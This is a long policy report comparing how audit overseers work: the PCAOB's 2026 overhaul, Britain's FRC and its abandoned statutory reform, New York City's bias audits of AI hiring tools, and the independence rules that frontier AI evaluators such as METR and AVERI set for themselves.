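The argument about cost is weaker than it looks. Bloomberg Law puts the American capital market at $73 trillion, so the board's latest annual levy of $306 million comes to about 42 cents per $100,000. Doxey and colleagues put the yearly losses from restatements at about $25 per $100,000. The levy would pay for itself if the board prevented additional losses equal to a sixtieth of that amount. This comparison leaves out the higher audit fees that companies pay because of inspection, which could well exceed the levy.

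The complaint about accountability is partly about how the SEC used its powers, since it could have rejected the budgets it approved. The board must also publish a report on every inspection of a public-company auditor. No other American regulator with inspection powers has this duty, according to Kramer on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. These reports leave out a great deal, but they gave the former member and other critics much of their evidence. The complaint about the chair's power seems fair, and the board could fix it by changing its own bylaws.

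Defenders also say that inspection helps honest auditors. An auditor who wants to refuse a client's aggressive accounting can point to the board's rules and warn that an inspector may read the file. Merging the board into the SEC would not necessarily weaken this protection, and the SEC did close BF Borgers. But the SEC has had its own enforcement failures. It dropped its administrative cases against Middendorf and Wada, along with 40 others, because of improper access to files on its servers.

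### Abolition fails and the leadership changes

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have eliminated the PCAOB. Project 2025, a set of proposals that conservative groups prepared for the next Republican president, had also recommended abolishing it. The Senate removed the provision, and the final law left the board in place.

The SEC then used its existing powers to replace all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and require a substantial reduction in staff. Demetrios Logothetis became chairman in early 2026 after 40 years at Ernst & Young (EY), according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*. The new leadership still included insiders. George Botic, the member who stayed, had previously run the inspections programme, and Steven Laughton, a new member, had been a senior PCAOB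 employee.

Kramer is concerned that Logothetis and his chief of staff both used to work at EY, as did the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on a firm's appeal against an inspection finding. EY's deficiency rate fell especially sharply in the first reports issued under the new board. Kramer does not claim that any of the three intervened for EY, but he wants confirmation that they stayed out of decisions about their old firm. In July 2026 the law firm King & Spalding told clients that there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings successfully.

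### The changes of 2026

Logothetis has called the redesign of inspections the board's top priority. In *Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at Forum for Auditors of Small Businesses*, the chairman proposed concentrating on each firm's quality controls and using reviews of individual audits mainly to check what inspectors learn about those controls. Inspectors would also use firms' own assessments to find risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). The board has invited outside experts to join a council that would help plan the new system.

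Logothetis compares the board to the air safety regulator and says its main job is to prevent crashes. In an audit of Coca-Cola, his last client at EY, inspectors would focus on income tax because it is the company's biggest risk. He denies that this would make inspections softer, and says in CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board’s credibility problem* that inspectors might even look at more files.

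Some evidence supports his approach, since firms' own inspections seem to improve later audits when the internal programme is sound. If quality controls work, they also protect clients whose audits no inspector reads.

The risks are serious, though. Peer reviewers before 2002 also judged firms mainly by their quality controls, and they passed Andersen. If firms' own assessments help decide what inspectors examine, firms will be able to predict inspections more easily, and KPMG's conduct shows how they might use that knowledge. The public may also learn less, because criticism of quality controls is kept secret at first. Unless Congress changes that rule, a shift towards those controls could move the most important findings into the secret part of the reports.

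The board has also relaxed the rules for those controls. In May 2024, it adopted a new standard, QC 1000, to make firms improve their quality controls significantly (PCAOB, 2026). Logothetis justified revising it by citing comments that some requirements were costlier than expected and might not improve audits as intended (CFO Brew, *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*). The board voted on September 9 to ease the standard (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the changes on November 2, and the standard takes effect on December 15 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

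Removing a costly requirement would be sensible if it did little for quality, but the board eased the standard before it took effect, so nobody had seen how the original would work in practice. The new inspections would also depend heavily on the standard.

Investors are losing an advocate inside the organisation while these changes are under way. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the board was planning in August to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks. The board still has an outside investor advisory group, which asked it in May to concentrate on the highest risks, including auditors based in China.

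The board's changes to enforcement go in the opposite direction. Prickett (2026) reported in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* that the board created five specialist units in November to investigate misconduct in key areas. They are starting from a low level of enforcement. The consultancy Brattle's review of cases brought by the board and the SEC, *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors* (2026), found that total enforcement had fallen substantially the year before.

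## Britain's audit regulator and its unfinished reform

American law gives the PCAOB a compulsory levy and direct power over audit firms. Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) also stands outside the profession and inspects major audits, but its legal position is much weaker. In 2018 voluntary payments from companies still funded about half of its work, and the accountants' own institutes decided which firms could audit.

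The FRC became a regulator gradually. The *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* (2018), which John Kingman wrote for BEIS, the business department, traces it to 1990, when it took over the oversight of accounting standards from six professional bodies. It was a private company, and successive governments kept expanding its role. It became responsible for audit in 2005, and in 2016, under European rules, the government made it the legal authority for auditing standards, inspections and enforcement.

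At the same time, the government told the FRC to delegate to the institutes "to the maximum extent possible". The FRC kept responsibility for inspecting audits of "public interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. The institutes registered all auditors and inspected most other audits.

### How the regulator grades audits

The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) covers 116 audits, 103 of them by the six largest firms. The FRC inspects the 12 largest firms every year and the rest at least once every three or six years. Like the PCAOB, it chooses audits mainly by risk and reviews only the most important parts of each.

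British inspectors give each audit one of four grades: good, limited improvements required, improvements required, or significant improvements required. The FRC's headline figure is the share of audits in the top two grades. For example, inspectors reviewed 14 audits by the accounting firm BDO, according to its *ARAQ (Annual Review of Audit Quality) report* (2026). Seven were in the top two grades, six required improvements and one required significant improvements, so BDO scored 50%.

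The FRC has published reports on each major firm since 2012. It also lists the companies whose audits it has inspected, as Brown wanted the PCAOB to do, but it reports grades by firm, not by company.

Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) is more open about the largest firms' quality controls than its American counterpart, the PCAOB, which at first keeps criticism of those controls secret. The FRC's 2026 review names four areas of weakness at BDO and reports none at KPMG. For the next six firms, the FRC gives the details only to the firm concerned.

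### Carillion and the Kingman review

Carillion, a large construction company audited by KPMG, collapsed in January 2018. Two parliamentary committees accused the FRC of being timid and too close to the firms it regulated, and in April the government asked Kingman to review the regulator. Kingman did not investigate Carillion's collapse, so his review cannot show that a stronger regulator would have prevented it.

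Jayne-Anne Gadhia, whom the government chose to chair the FRC in 2026, doubts that audit failure was the main cause of Carillion's collapse. According to Board Agenda's *FRC should be able to demand that firms share information* (2026), she told MPs that Carillion itself had created the information it gave its auditors. But companies do this in every audit, and the auditor's job is to check that information.

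The most serious gap the Kingman review found was in the FRC's power over firms. If the FRC thought a firm's work was generally poor, it could publish a critical report but could not order the firm to change. It could bring a case over an individual audit, but only the institutes, which Kingman described as in effect the firms' trade association, could remove the firm from the register. The audit regulators of the United States, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands could all affect a firm's registration.

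The FRC's budget was £36.3 million, and about half came from companies that could have refused to pay. Kingman saw a clear danger that this would make the FRC reluctant to "bite the hand that feeds". A 2004 law already allowed the government to make these payments compulsory, but the government had not done so.

Kingman also found evidence that the FRC was too close to the profession. Between 2016 and 2018, the FRC advertised only one of 21 board, council and committee vacancies in the national press, and it sometimes relied on the Big Four's alumni networks to fill such posts. Inspectors had to wait three years before inspecting a former employer, but managers had some discretion over other staff. Kingman accepted that the FRC needed to hire people from the Big Four, as its foreign counterparts do. He recommended keeping them out of any regulation of their old firms and, for the foreseeable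 future, setting no time limit on this restriction.

Audit firms wanted a regulator that would help them improve, and they suggested the air safety regulator as a model. Logothetis has since made the same comparison for the PCAOB. Kingman replied to the firms that an airline already has an overwhelming commercial reason to avoid crashes, while auditors are under much weaker commercial pressure to do rigorous work. The objection is strong because audit clients, unlike airline passengers, may prefer less rigorous safeguards.

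### The replacement that Parliament never created

Kingman proposed replacing the FRC with an Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority (ARGA), which would have statutory powers and be funded by a compulsory levy. ARGA would register the auditors of public interest entities itself. It could order companies to correct their accounts without having to go to court first, and in serious cases it could make a company replace its auditor. It could also take action against any director responsible for false accounts, whereas the FRC could pursue only those who belonged to a professional body.

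Kingman wanted ARGA to have penalties less drastic than closing a firm. He pointed to Canada, where the regulator can temporarily ban a firm from competing for new clients. The PCAOB could have used such a ban to stop BF Borgers from growing.

The FRC made many of the changes without waiting for a new law. It now keeps its own register of the auditors of public interest entities and can attach conditions to a firm's registration, though it publishes few of these conditions. It also persuaded the largest firms to separate their audit work from their other business. Kingman told MPs, in evidence recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Delivering audit reform* (2024), that the house had been "impressively rebuilt" but still stood on "inadequate foundations". He assumed the FRC had compromised in its negotiations with the firms, and he feared a gradual return to old habits.

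The government shelved the reform in November 2023, and Labour revived it after taking power, according to City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to 'avoid' costs on firms*. AB magazine's *Government reneges on audit reform* notes that by then it contained only a fraction of the original proposals. In July 2025 ministers postponed the draft bill, blaming the volume of legislation before Parliament. On January 19, 2026, the responsible minister, Blair McDougall (2026), told the Business and Trade Committee that the government would not even consult on the reforms.

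McDougall gave three reasons. The government's priority was to grow the economy and reduce bureaucracy, and some of the reforms would raise companies' costs. Audit and its regulation had improved considerably since Carillion, which made major reform less urgent. Parliament was also short of time. McDougall still promised to put the FRC on "a proper statutory footing" when time allowed, but in July there was no sign of when that would be.

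The first reason is a fair objection to new duties for companies, but a poor one to stronger FRC powers over auditors, which even the accountants did not oppose. *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (ICAEW, 2026) reports that the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales was disappointed by the decision and that its chief executive wanted the FRC to have "all the tools it needs". Kingman had told MPs in 2024 that the Big Four were not particularly opposed either. He guessed that the previous government had worried about appearing to create red tape.

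The government instead consulted on simpler corporate reporting from September 7 to November 30, 2026. The proposals would exempt more companies from audits, according to *UK consultation considers wider audit exemption for medium-sized firms* (Umesh, 2026).

### Whether British audits improved

The inspection results give some support to McDougall's claim that audits have improved. In 2017/18 the FRC wanted at least 90% of each firm's audits of FTSE 350 companies, the largest on the London market, to earn one of its top two grades. No firm reached that target, and results had fallen after five years of improvement. The table shows the share of all inspected audits that passed in later years. The FRC counts its top two grades as passes, while the institutes count audits they consider good or generally acceptable.

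| Inspection year | FRC: six largest firms | FRC: other firms | Institutes: six largest firms | Institutes: other firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 74% | 22% | 90% | 72% |
| 2022/23 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 76% |
| 2023/24 | 74% | 21% | 88% | 85% |
| 2024/25 | 86% | 38% | 90% | 81% |
| 2025/26 | 83% | 46% | 92% | 92% |

Each of the Big Four has scored at least 89% in both of the last two years. EY and PwC had scored only 76% in 2023/24, according to International Accounting Bulletin. BDO stayed at 50%, and the FRC called the firm's level of recurring faults unacceptable. Across all firms, the number of audits in the worst grade fell from ten to three in a year.

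The evidence therefore supports McDougall's claim well for the Big Four but much less well for other firms. The 46% for firms outside the largest six is based on only 13 audits, and the FRC inspects different small firms each year. The latest figure for the largest six includes lower-risk audits that inspectors added to make the sample more representative. These probably didn't raise the figure much, since the FRC found no significant difference between them and the riskier audits.

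The institutes pass a much larger share of audits than the FRC does, especially at smaller firms. In 2023/24 they passed 85% of the audits they inspected at these firms, while the FRC passed 21%. The FRC suggests that part of the gap may reflect the size and complexity of the audits, because the institutes inspect audits of private companies, charities and pension schemes. That is plausible, but the institutes may also be more lenient. Anantharaman found that American peer reviewers often were. Having the institutes and the FRC inspect the same audits would help to settle the question.

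British audit inspection results have improved, while results worldwide have got worse since 2022. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) collects inspection results for six global audit networks, including the Big Four. IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026), with data from 52 jurisdictions, reports that 35% of the inspected audits of listed public interest entities had at least one finding, meaning a significant failure to meet auditing standards. The rate fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, then rose to 32%, 34% and 35% in the next three surveys.

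IFIAR and the networks had agreed to aim for a rate of 24% by 2027, but the rate is moving away from that target. IFIAR warns that its survey does not directly measure changes in audit quality or show how severe each finding is. Its rate also cannot be compared with the FRC's, because an audit with a finding is not necessarily one that the FRC would fail.

Forty-one regulators told IFIAR that they publish findings from individual audits, but only eight of these name the audit firm, and just one of the eight also names the audited company. Britain is therefore unusual in publishing results by firm, even though its regulator has weaker legal powers than some others.

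### How far persuasion can go

Britain's progress does not prove that voluntary oversight works, because the FRC inspects audits under a legal mandate. During a formal investigation it can also compel audit firms, and in more recent cases companies, to provide information. The information powers Gadhia wants would therefore matter most outside formal investigations, where the FRC relies more on cooperation.

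Audit firms also made their changes while they expected Parliament to create ARGA. American accountants accepted stricter peer review in 1977 and 1988 under a similar threat. Now that the British government has dropped its bill, the firms have less reason to comply when the FRC asks for something it cannot require. The FRC is also carrying out fewer inspections and relying more on its assessments of firms' quality controls, so if audits get worse, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

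Stronger powers would not solve every problem. Prem Sikka, an accounting professor and member of the House of Lords, told the Business and Trade Committee that large companies and audit firms would still fund and staff a reformed regulator. He called its reliance on their experts "in-built capture". A compulsory levy would stop companies from withholding money, but it would not change the outlook of staff who have spent their careers at the Big Four.

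The FRC's oversight of actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension schemes, is a better test of what a board can do without legal power. Under a voluntary agreement that followed a 2005 review, the FRC supervises how the actuaries' professional body regulates its members, but it cannot enforce its views. More than 13 years later, the Kingman review found that the professional body was only beginning its first attempt to regulate the quality of actuaries' work. Kingman saw a real risk that outsiders thought the oversight was far more thorough than it was.

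Kingman advised the government to create legal powers if it wanted effective independent oversight of actuaries. The Treasury has decided not to create them for now, according to letters it released on November 27, 2026. Wraight's *Treasury rules out statutory regulation of actuaries and keeps FRC in charge* (2026) reports that the Treasury considers independent regulation "necessary and important" but wants the FRC to continue on a voluntary basis.

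## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. Employers have had to have their hiring software audited since July 2023, but the law did not create a body to register, inspect or discipline the auditors. Nor does anyone have a role similar to that of the FRC, which can at least ask the actuaries' professional body how it supervises its members.

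New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

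The law does not set a pass mark, so an employer that has published a terrible result can keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Who can be an auditor, and what they calculate

The city's rules require an independent auditor to be capable of objective and impartial judgement. The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor cannot work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either.

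These rules don't require auditors to hold a licence, pass an exam or register. Employers choose and pay their own auditors, so that conflict of interest remains. The ban on working for the vendor applies only during the audit, so an auditor could take a job there once the audit ends.

The main calculation compares how often the software selects people from different groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 30 of the men and 20 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one to get the "impact ratio", which is 1.0 for men and 0.67 for women. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

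Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and justifies a closer look. A ratio of 0.67 would therefore worry an employer's lawyers, but Local Law 144 requires the employer only to publish it.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 15 are men and five are women, the ratio for women is 5% divided by 15%, or 0.33.

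### Employers that decided the law did not apply

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how much weight each said it gave the scores.

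*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and Data & Society in America, examined 46 public comments on the draft rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the city did.

The critics seem to have been right. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as job applicants would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and contacting employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

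Of the 391 employers, 124 were not advertising jobs in New York at the time, so they had no reason to publish anything. Only 14 of the other 267 had posted an audit. The students could have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants, and the sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates.

Wright and colleagues could not say how many employers had broken the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use hiring software, might have decided that its software was exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. They call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one violating the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

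Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fines. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in interviews cited by Wright and colleagues, auditors said that many tools, perhaps most, fell below that level, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them.

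Later evidence makes the published audits look less selective. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024, 53% of which contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That share is not directly comparable with the earlier figure, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, but at least some employers were willing to publish unflattering results.

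The law may have had some effect on employers that posted nothing. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some had stopped using the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Avoiding the tools reduces bias by software but not necessarily bias in hiring, because human recruiters can also discriminate and the law does not require audits of them.

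### Audits that nobody checked properly

Gerchick and colleagues did much of the work an inspector might have done, although they could see only what employers, vendors and auditors had published. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so the team spent hundreds of hours finding and processing them. The 116 audits came from 11 auditors.

Auditors are supposed to rely on data from the tool's real use, but they can use test data if there is too little real data. About 16% of the audit reports used test data, and some of it was worthless. In one case, a random number generator produced the scores of fake applicants. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. A biased tool could easily look fair in tests like these.

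Some tables also had arithmetic errors, with selection rates that did not match the numbers of applicants and selections printed beside them. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. This seems to be mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when looking for the highest rate, so readers could not safely compare one audit with another.

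Missing information was a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. For example, software that advances 30 of 100 men and 27 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all 50 were women whom the software rejected, the true rate for women would be 27 out of 150, or 18%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case is unlikely, but when they assumed instead that applicants with missing demographic data had the same mix of groups as the others, the share was still 28%, high enough to make a favorable result doubtful. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked this data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found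 no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

The city's rules caused some of these weaknesses. They allow auditors to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's own example seems to merge data from different jobs and employers. Merging can hide bias. If the software advances 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women at one company, and the reverse at another, the less favoured sex at each company advances at 0.67 times the rate of the other. The combined data show 50 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women advancing, so the audit reports a ratio of 1.0.

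Other problems would not be visible in a published audit. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. One auditor said that the guidance on choosing data was so loose that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor said their own firm would never do this, but a reader could not tell whether another firm had.

Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules prohibit. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women. Auditors also struggled to get data from software vendors, because the law places duties only on employers. These interviews cannot show how common the problems were, because the researchers sent just 42 invitations and some auditors with published work declined to take part.

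The interviewees did not agree on what an auditor was. Some audited clients and also advised them on reducing bias, while others thought giving that advice would destroy their independence. Two pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. According to the interviews, some employers had another of their own departments do the audit, arguing that it was independent. This appears to violate the city's rule against auditors who work for the employer.

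### A city that waited for complaints

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. Complaints are a poor way to find violations because applicants often don't know that software has screened them, especially if an employer illegally fails to tell them. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action a year later.

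In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found only one. So the vague definition was not the only obstacle, since the department had also missed possible violations that it could have found.

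The department had reviewed some bias audits, but the Comptroller found those reviews inadequate too. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently, kept incomplete records and did little to look for violations on its own. They work for a firm that performs these audits and would benefit from tougher enforcement, but their account is consistent with the others. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

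Enforcement may now improve under Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, who became the department's commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early initiatives on hidden fees and subscriptions. By the autumn he was also setting out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

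The department also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. These changes could reduce its reliance on complaints. But the city has apparently not changed the law's definitions or its rules on auditors since 2023. In November the law firm WilmerHale advised companies to list their automated hiring tools, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

### What an oversight board would have fixed

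An oversight board like the PCAOB would have done little about employers that exempted themselves, because it supervises auditors and would not notice an employer that never hired one. American securities law largely avoids this problem because anyone can check whether a company is listed. Wright and colleagues suggest a similar fix for New York, where the law would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Only lawmakers or the department could make that change.

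A board could have helped somewhat with enforcement. If auditors had to file every completed audit with it, the city could compare the filings with employers' websites and find employers that had paid for an audit but not posted it. But the city could get much of this benefit without a board. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcement agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place.

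A board would have made the most difference to the auditors' work. An inspector with access to the working papers could have caught the random scores, the invented share of women and the in-house auditors. They could also have checked whether an auditor had picked favourable data, which even a careful reader cannot tell from the published audit.

But inspection alone would not have been enough. Gerchick and colleagues found that only a small part of the problems came from breaking the rules. The city allowed auditors to combine data from several employers and to compare scores with the median, so an inspector who checked only for compliance would have approved audits that did this. The board would also have needed the power to write better standards, as the PCAOB can for financial audits.

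New York probably didn't need a new institution to oversee bias auditors. With only 11 known auditors and 116 known audits in 16 months, a small team inside the department could have inspected every audit, if it had the expertise and the power to demand working papers and ban bad auditors.

Stricter inspection could also have backfired while employers were free to exempt themselves. It would probably have made audits more expensive and more likely to reveal bias, giving employers another reason to decide they didn't need one. When the PCAOB's arrival drove many small firms out of auditing listed companies, their clients still had to find another auditor, whereas many employers in New York could have gone without an audit.

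## Voluntary rules among AI evaluators

New York required employers to hire bias auditors, though nobody oversaw the auditors. Developers of frontier models, by contrast, can usually decide whether outside organisations test their models and on what terms, although Illinois will require large developers to commission outside audits from 2028. The existing rules are voluntary, and most of them come from the evaluators or the developers.

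### Who the evaluators are and who supports them

METR works unusually closely with developers. METR's *Updates* lists eight assessments of particular companies' models or safeguards between March and early November 2026, six involving Anthropic and two involving OpenAI. METR would lose a large part of its work if either company stopped inviting it.

Besides Apollo Research, evaluators include SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and Transluce, which builds tools for analysing what AI agents do. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) opened in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and is first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

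METR is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. In an earlier fundraising appeal in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. Barnes admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR has since tightened the rule without a regulator requiring it, and could loosen it just as freely. It has little financial reason to do so now, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

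AVERI also refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives. But it accepts free credits for using AI models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). METR accepts credits too. Credits are a weaker inducement than cash because an evaluator can't pay salaries with them, but large tests are expensive and a company can stop supplying the credits. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which studied 12 African evaluation projects, counts company credits as giving an evaluator only partial control of its resources. Among those projects, teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for the means to run them never had more than partial independence.

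Commercial firms are also entering the field. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture to create an evaluation practice. A large consultancy can probably survive losing one developer's goodwill more easily than a small nonprofit can, but it also has more business that could conflict with its findings.

Secret funding is worse than disclosed credits. In early 2025, the research group Epoch AI was criticized for not telling many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for its FrontierMath benchmark that OpenAI was paying for the work. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, which made its models' scores harder to trust. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start. It also withheld the solutions to some problems so that it could test OpenAI's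 models on them. The promise addresses secrecy, and withholding solutions addresses the risk that a company trains its models on the answers, but OpenAI still funded the benchmark.

Critics have also looked into the evaluators' donors. Much of the money behind AI safety research comes from people associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators had come under attack for these ties. Bak-Coleman (2026) traces personal links among the evaluators and between them and industry in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs another organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at Longview Philanthropy,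 whose pooled funds support METR.

These links would make impartial peer review harder to arrange, but they are not evidence that anyone softened a finding. A donor who fears AI would presumably welcome alarming results, while an evaluator who hopes for a job at OpenAI might avoid them.

### What developers control

A developer first decides whether to have an outside assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines the safety framework of one company, which promises outside stress tests of its safeguards only if it deems them warranted and high-quality testing is available. The study scored the company 25% on having outsiders repeat its evaluations because the company made no explicit commitment to do so.

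A developer that invites an evaluator can limit what the evaluator sees and how long the work may take. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of restricted access and very short deadlines.

Developers also influence what the public learns. In a pilot described by MINT Research, AVERI tested a small version of Google's Gemini in the summer of 2026 on questions that Google could not see, while Google hid the model's inner workings from AVERI. Both sides put their encrypted material into a sealed part of a Google computer after approving the code that would run there. Hiding the questions matters because a developer that sees them can train its next model to answer them. But AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report, and the public never saw a score. The seal was also imperfect, since some of Google's code stayed hidden and Google's own services helped verify the system.

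For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed. Shlegeris notes that METR deliberately made the companies very hard to compare. This may have encouraged them to share more, since none risked ranking last, but it also left readers unable to tell which company should worry them most.

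In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their companies with "employee-like" privileges. By November, Kalkar and colleagues were warning that tensions over publishing the findings already threatened the evaluators' independence.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a contract that settles the evaluator's access, security duties, independence and legal protection in advance. It also suggests rotating evaluators so that they do not grow too close to one company. Security measures could include escorts, company-owned computers and rules for storing or deleting notes. These precautions are reasonable because evaluators can see trade secrets, but the paper warns that a developer with too much control over the notes could undermine the assessment.

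That control would also make it harder to check the evaluator later. If a developer keeps an embedded evaluator's notes or has them destroyed, nobody can properly inspect the evaluation without the developer's help. One of the paper's options, placing the notes in escrow, would reduce this problem if the holder were independent and a future inspector could demand the notes.

Evaluators have some leverage because they can give a poor rating to a company that withholds information. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch initially rated Google poorly on security because Google disclosed so little. Some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result. Assuming the worst puts pressure on secretive companies, but the evaluator may publish a wrong score.

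### The evaluators' own standards

The AI Evaluator Forum is the closest thing AI evaluators have to a trade association. Its 12 members include METR and Transluce, which founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In December 2025 the Forum issued AEF-1, a standard and checklist titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*.

Under AEF-1, evaluators should at least be able to send a model open-ended queries, and ideally be able to examine its internal workings. They should have enough computing power to explore and refine their tests, and enough time to be thorough. They should also control the evaluation's scope and methods and the presentation of its results.

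Only the developer can grant most of these conditions. An evaluator that doesn't get them can refuse the job, or do it and disclose what was missing. Neither choice forces the developer to change anything, and another evaluator may accept worse terms. Expulsion from the Forum would also be a weaker threat than it was for American accountants, because nobody needs the Forum's permission to evaluate a model.

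AEF-1 is still useful because outsiders can apply it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* compared the African projects with the standard and found that several fell short. In one international exercise, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new test tasks and analysed some of the results, but the institutes leading the exercise set the framework and ran the models. The study concluded that Kenya's institute lacked the independent access that AEF-1 calls for, even though its staff co-authored the report on the exercise.

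The standard's rules on conflicts of interest are less convincing. Bak-Coleman argues that they overlook recent employment and past consulting, are lenient about ties to family and friends, and let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators must disclose whether a competitor of the developer owns them, but the standard does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Some of these gaps would be easy to close. For example, the Forum could adopt a waiting period for former employees like the one for the FRC's inspectors. A waiting period would reduce an already small supply of experts, which may be why evaluators would hesitate to impose one on themselves.

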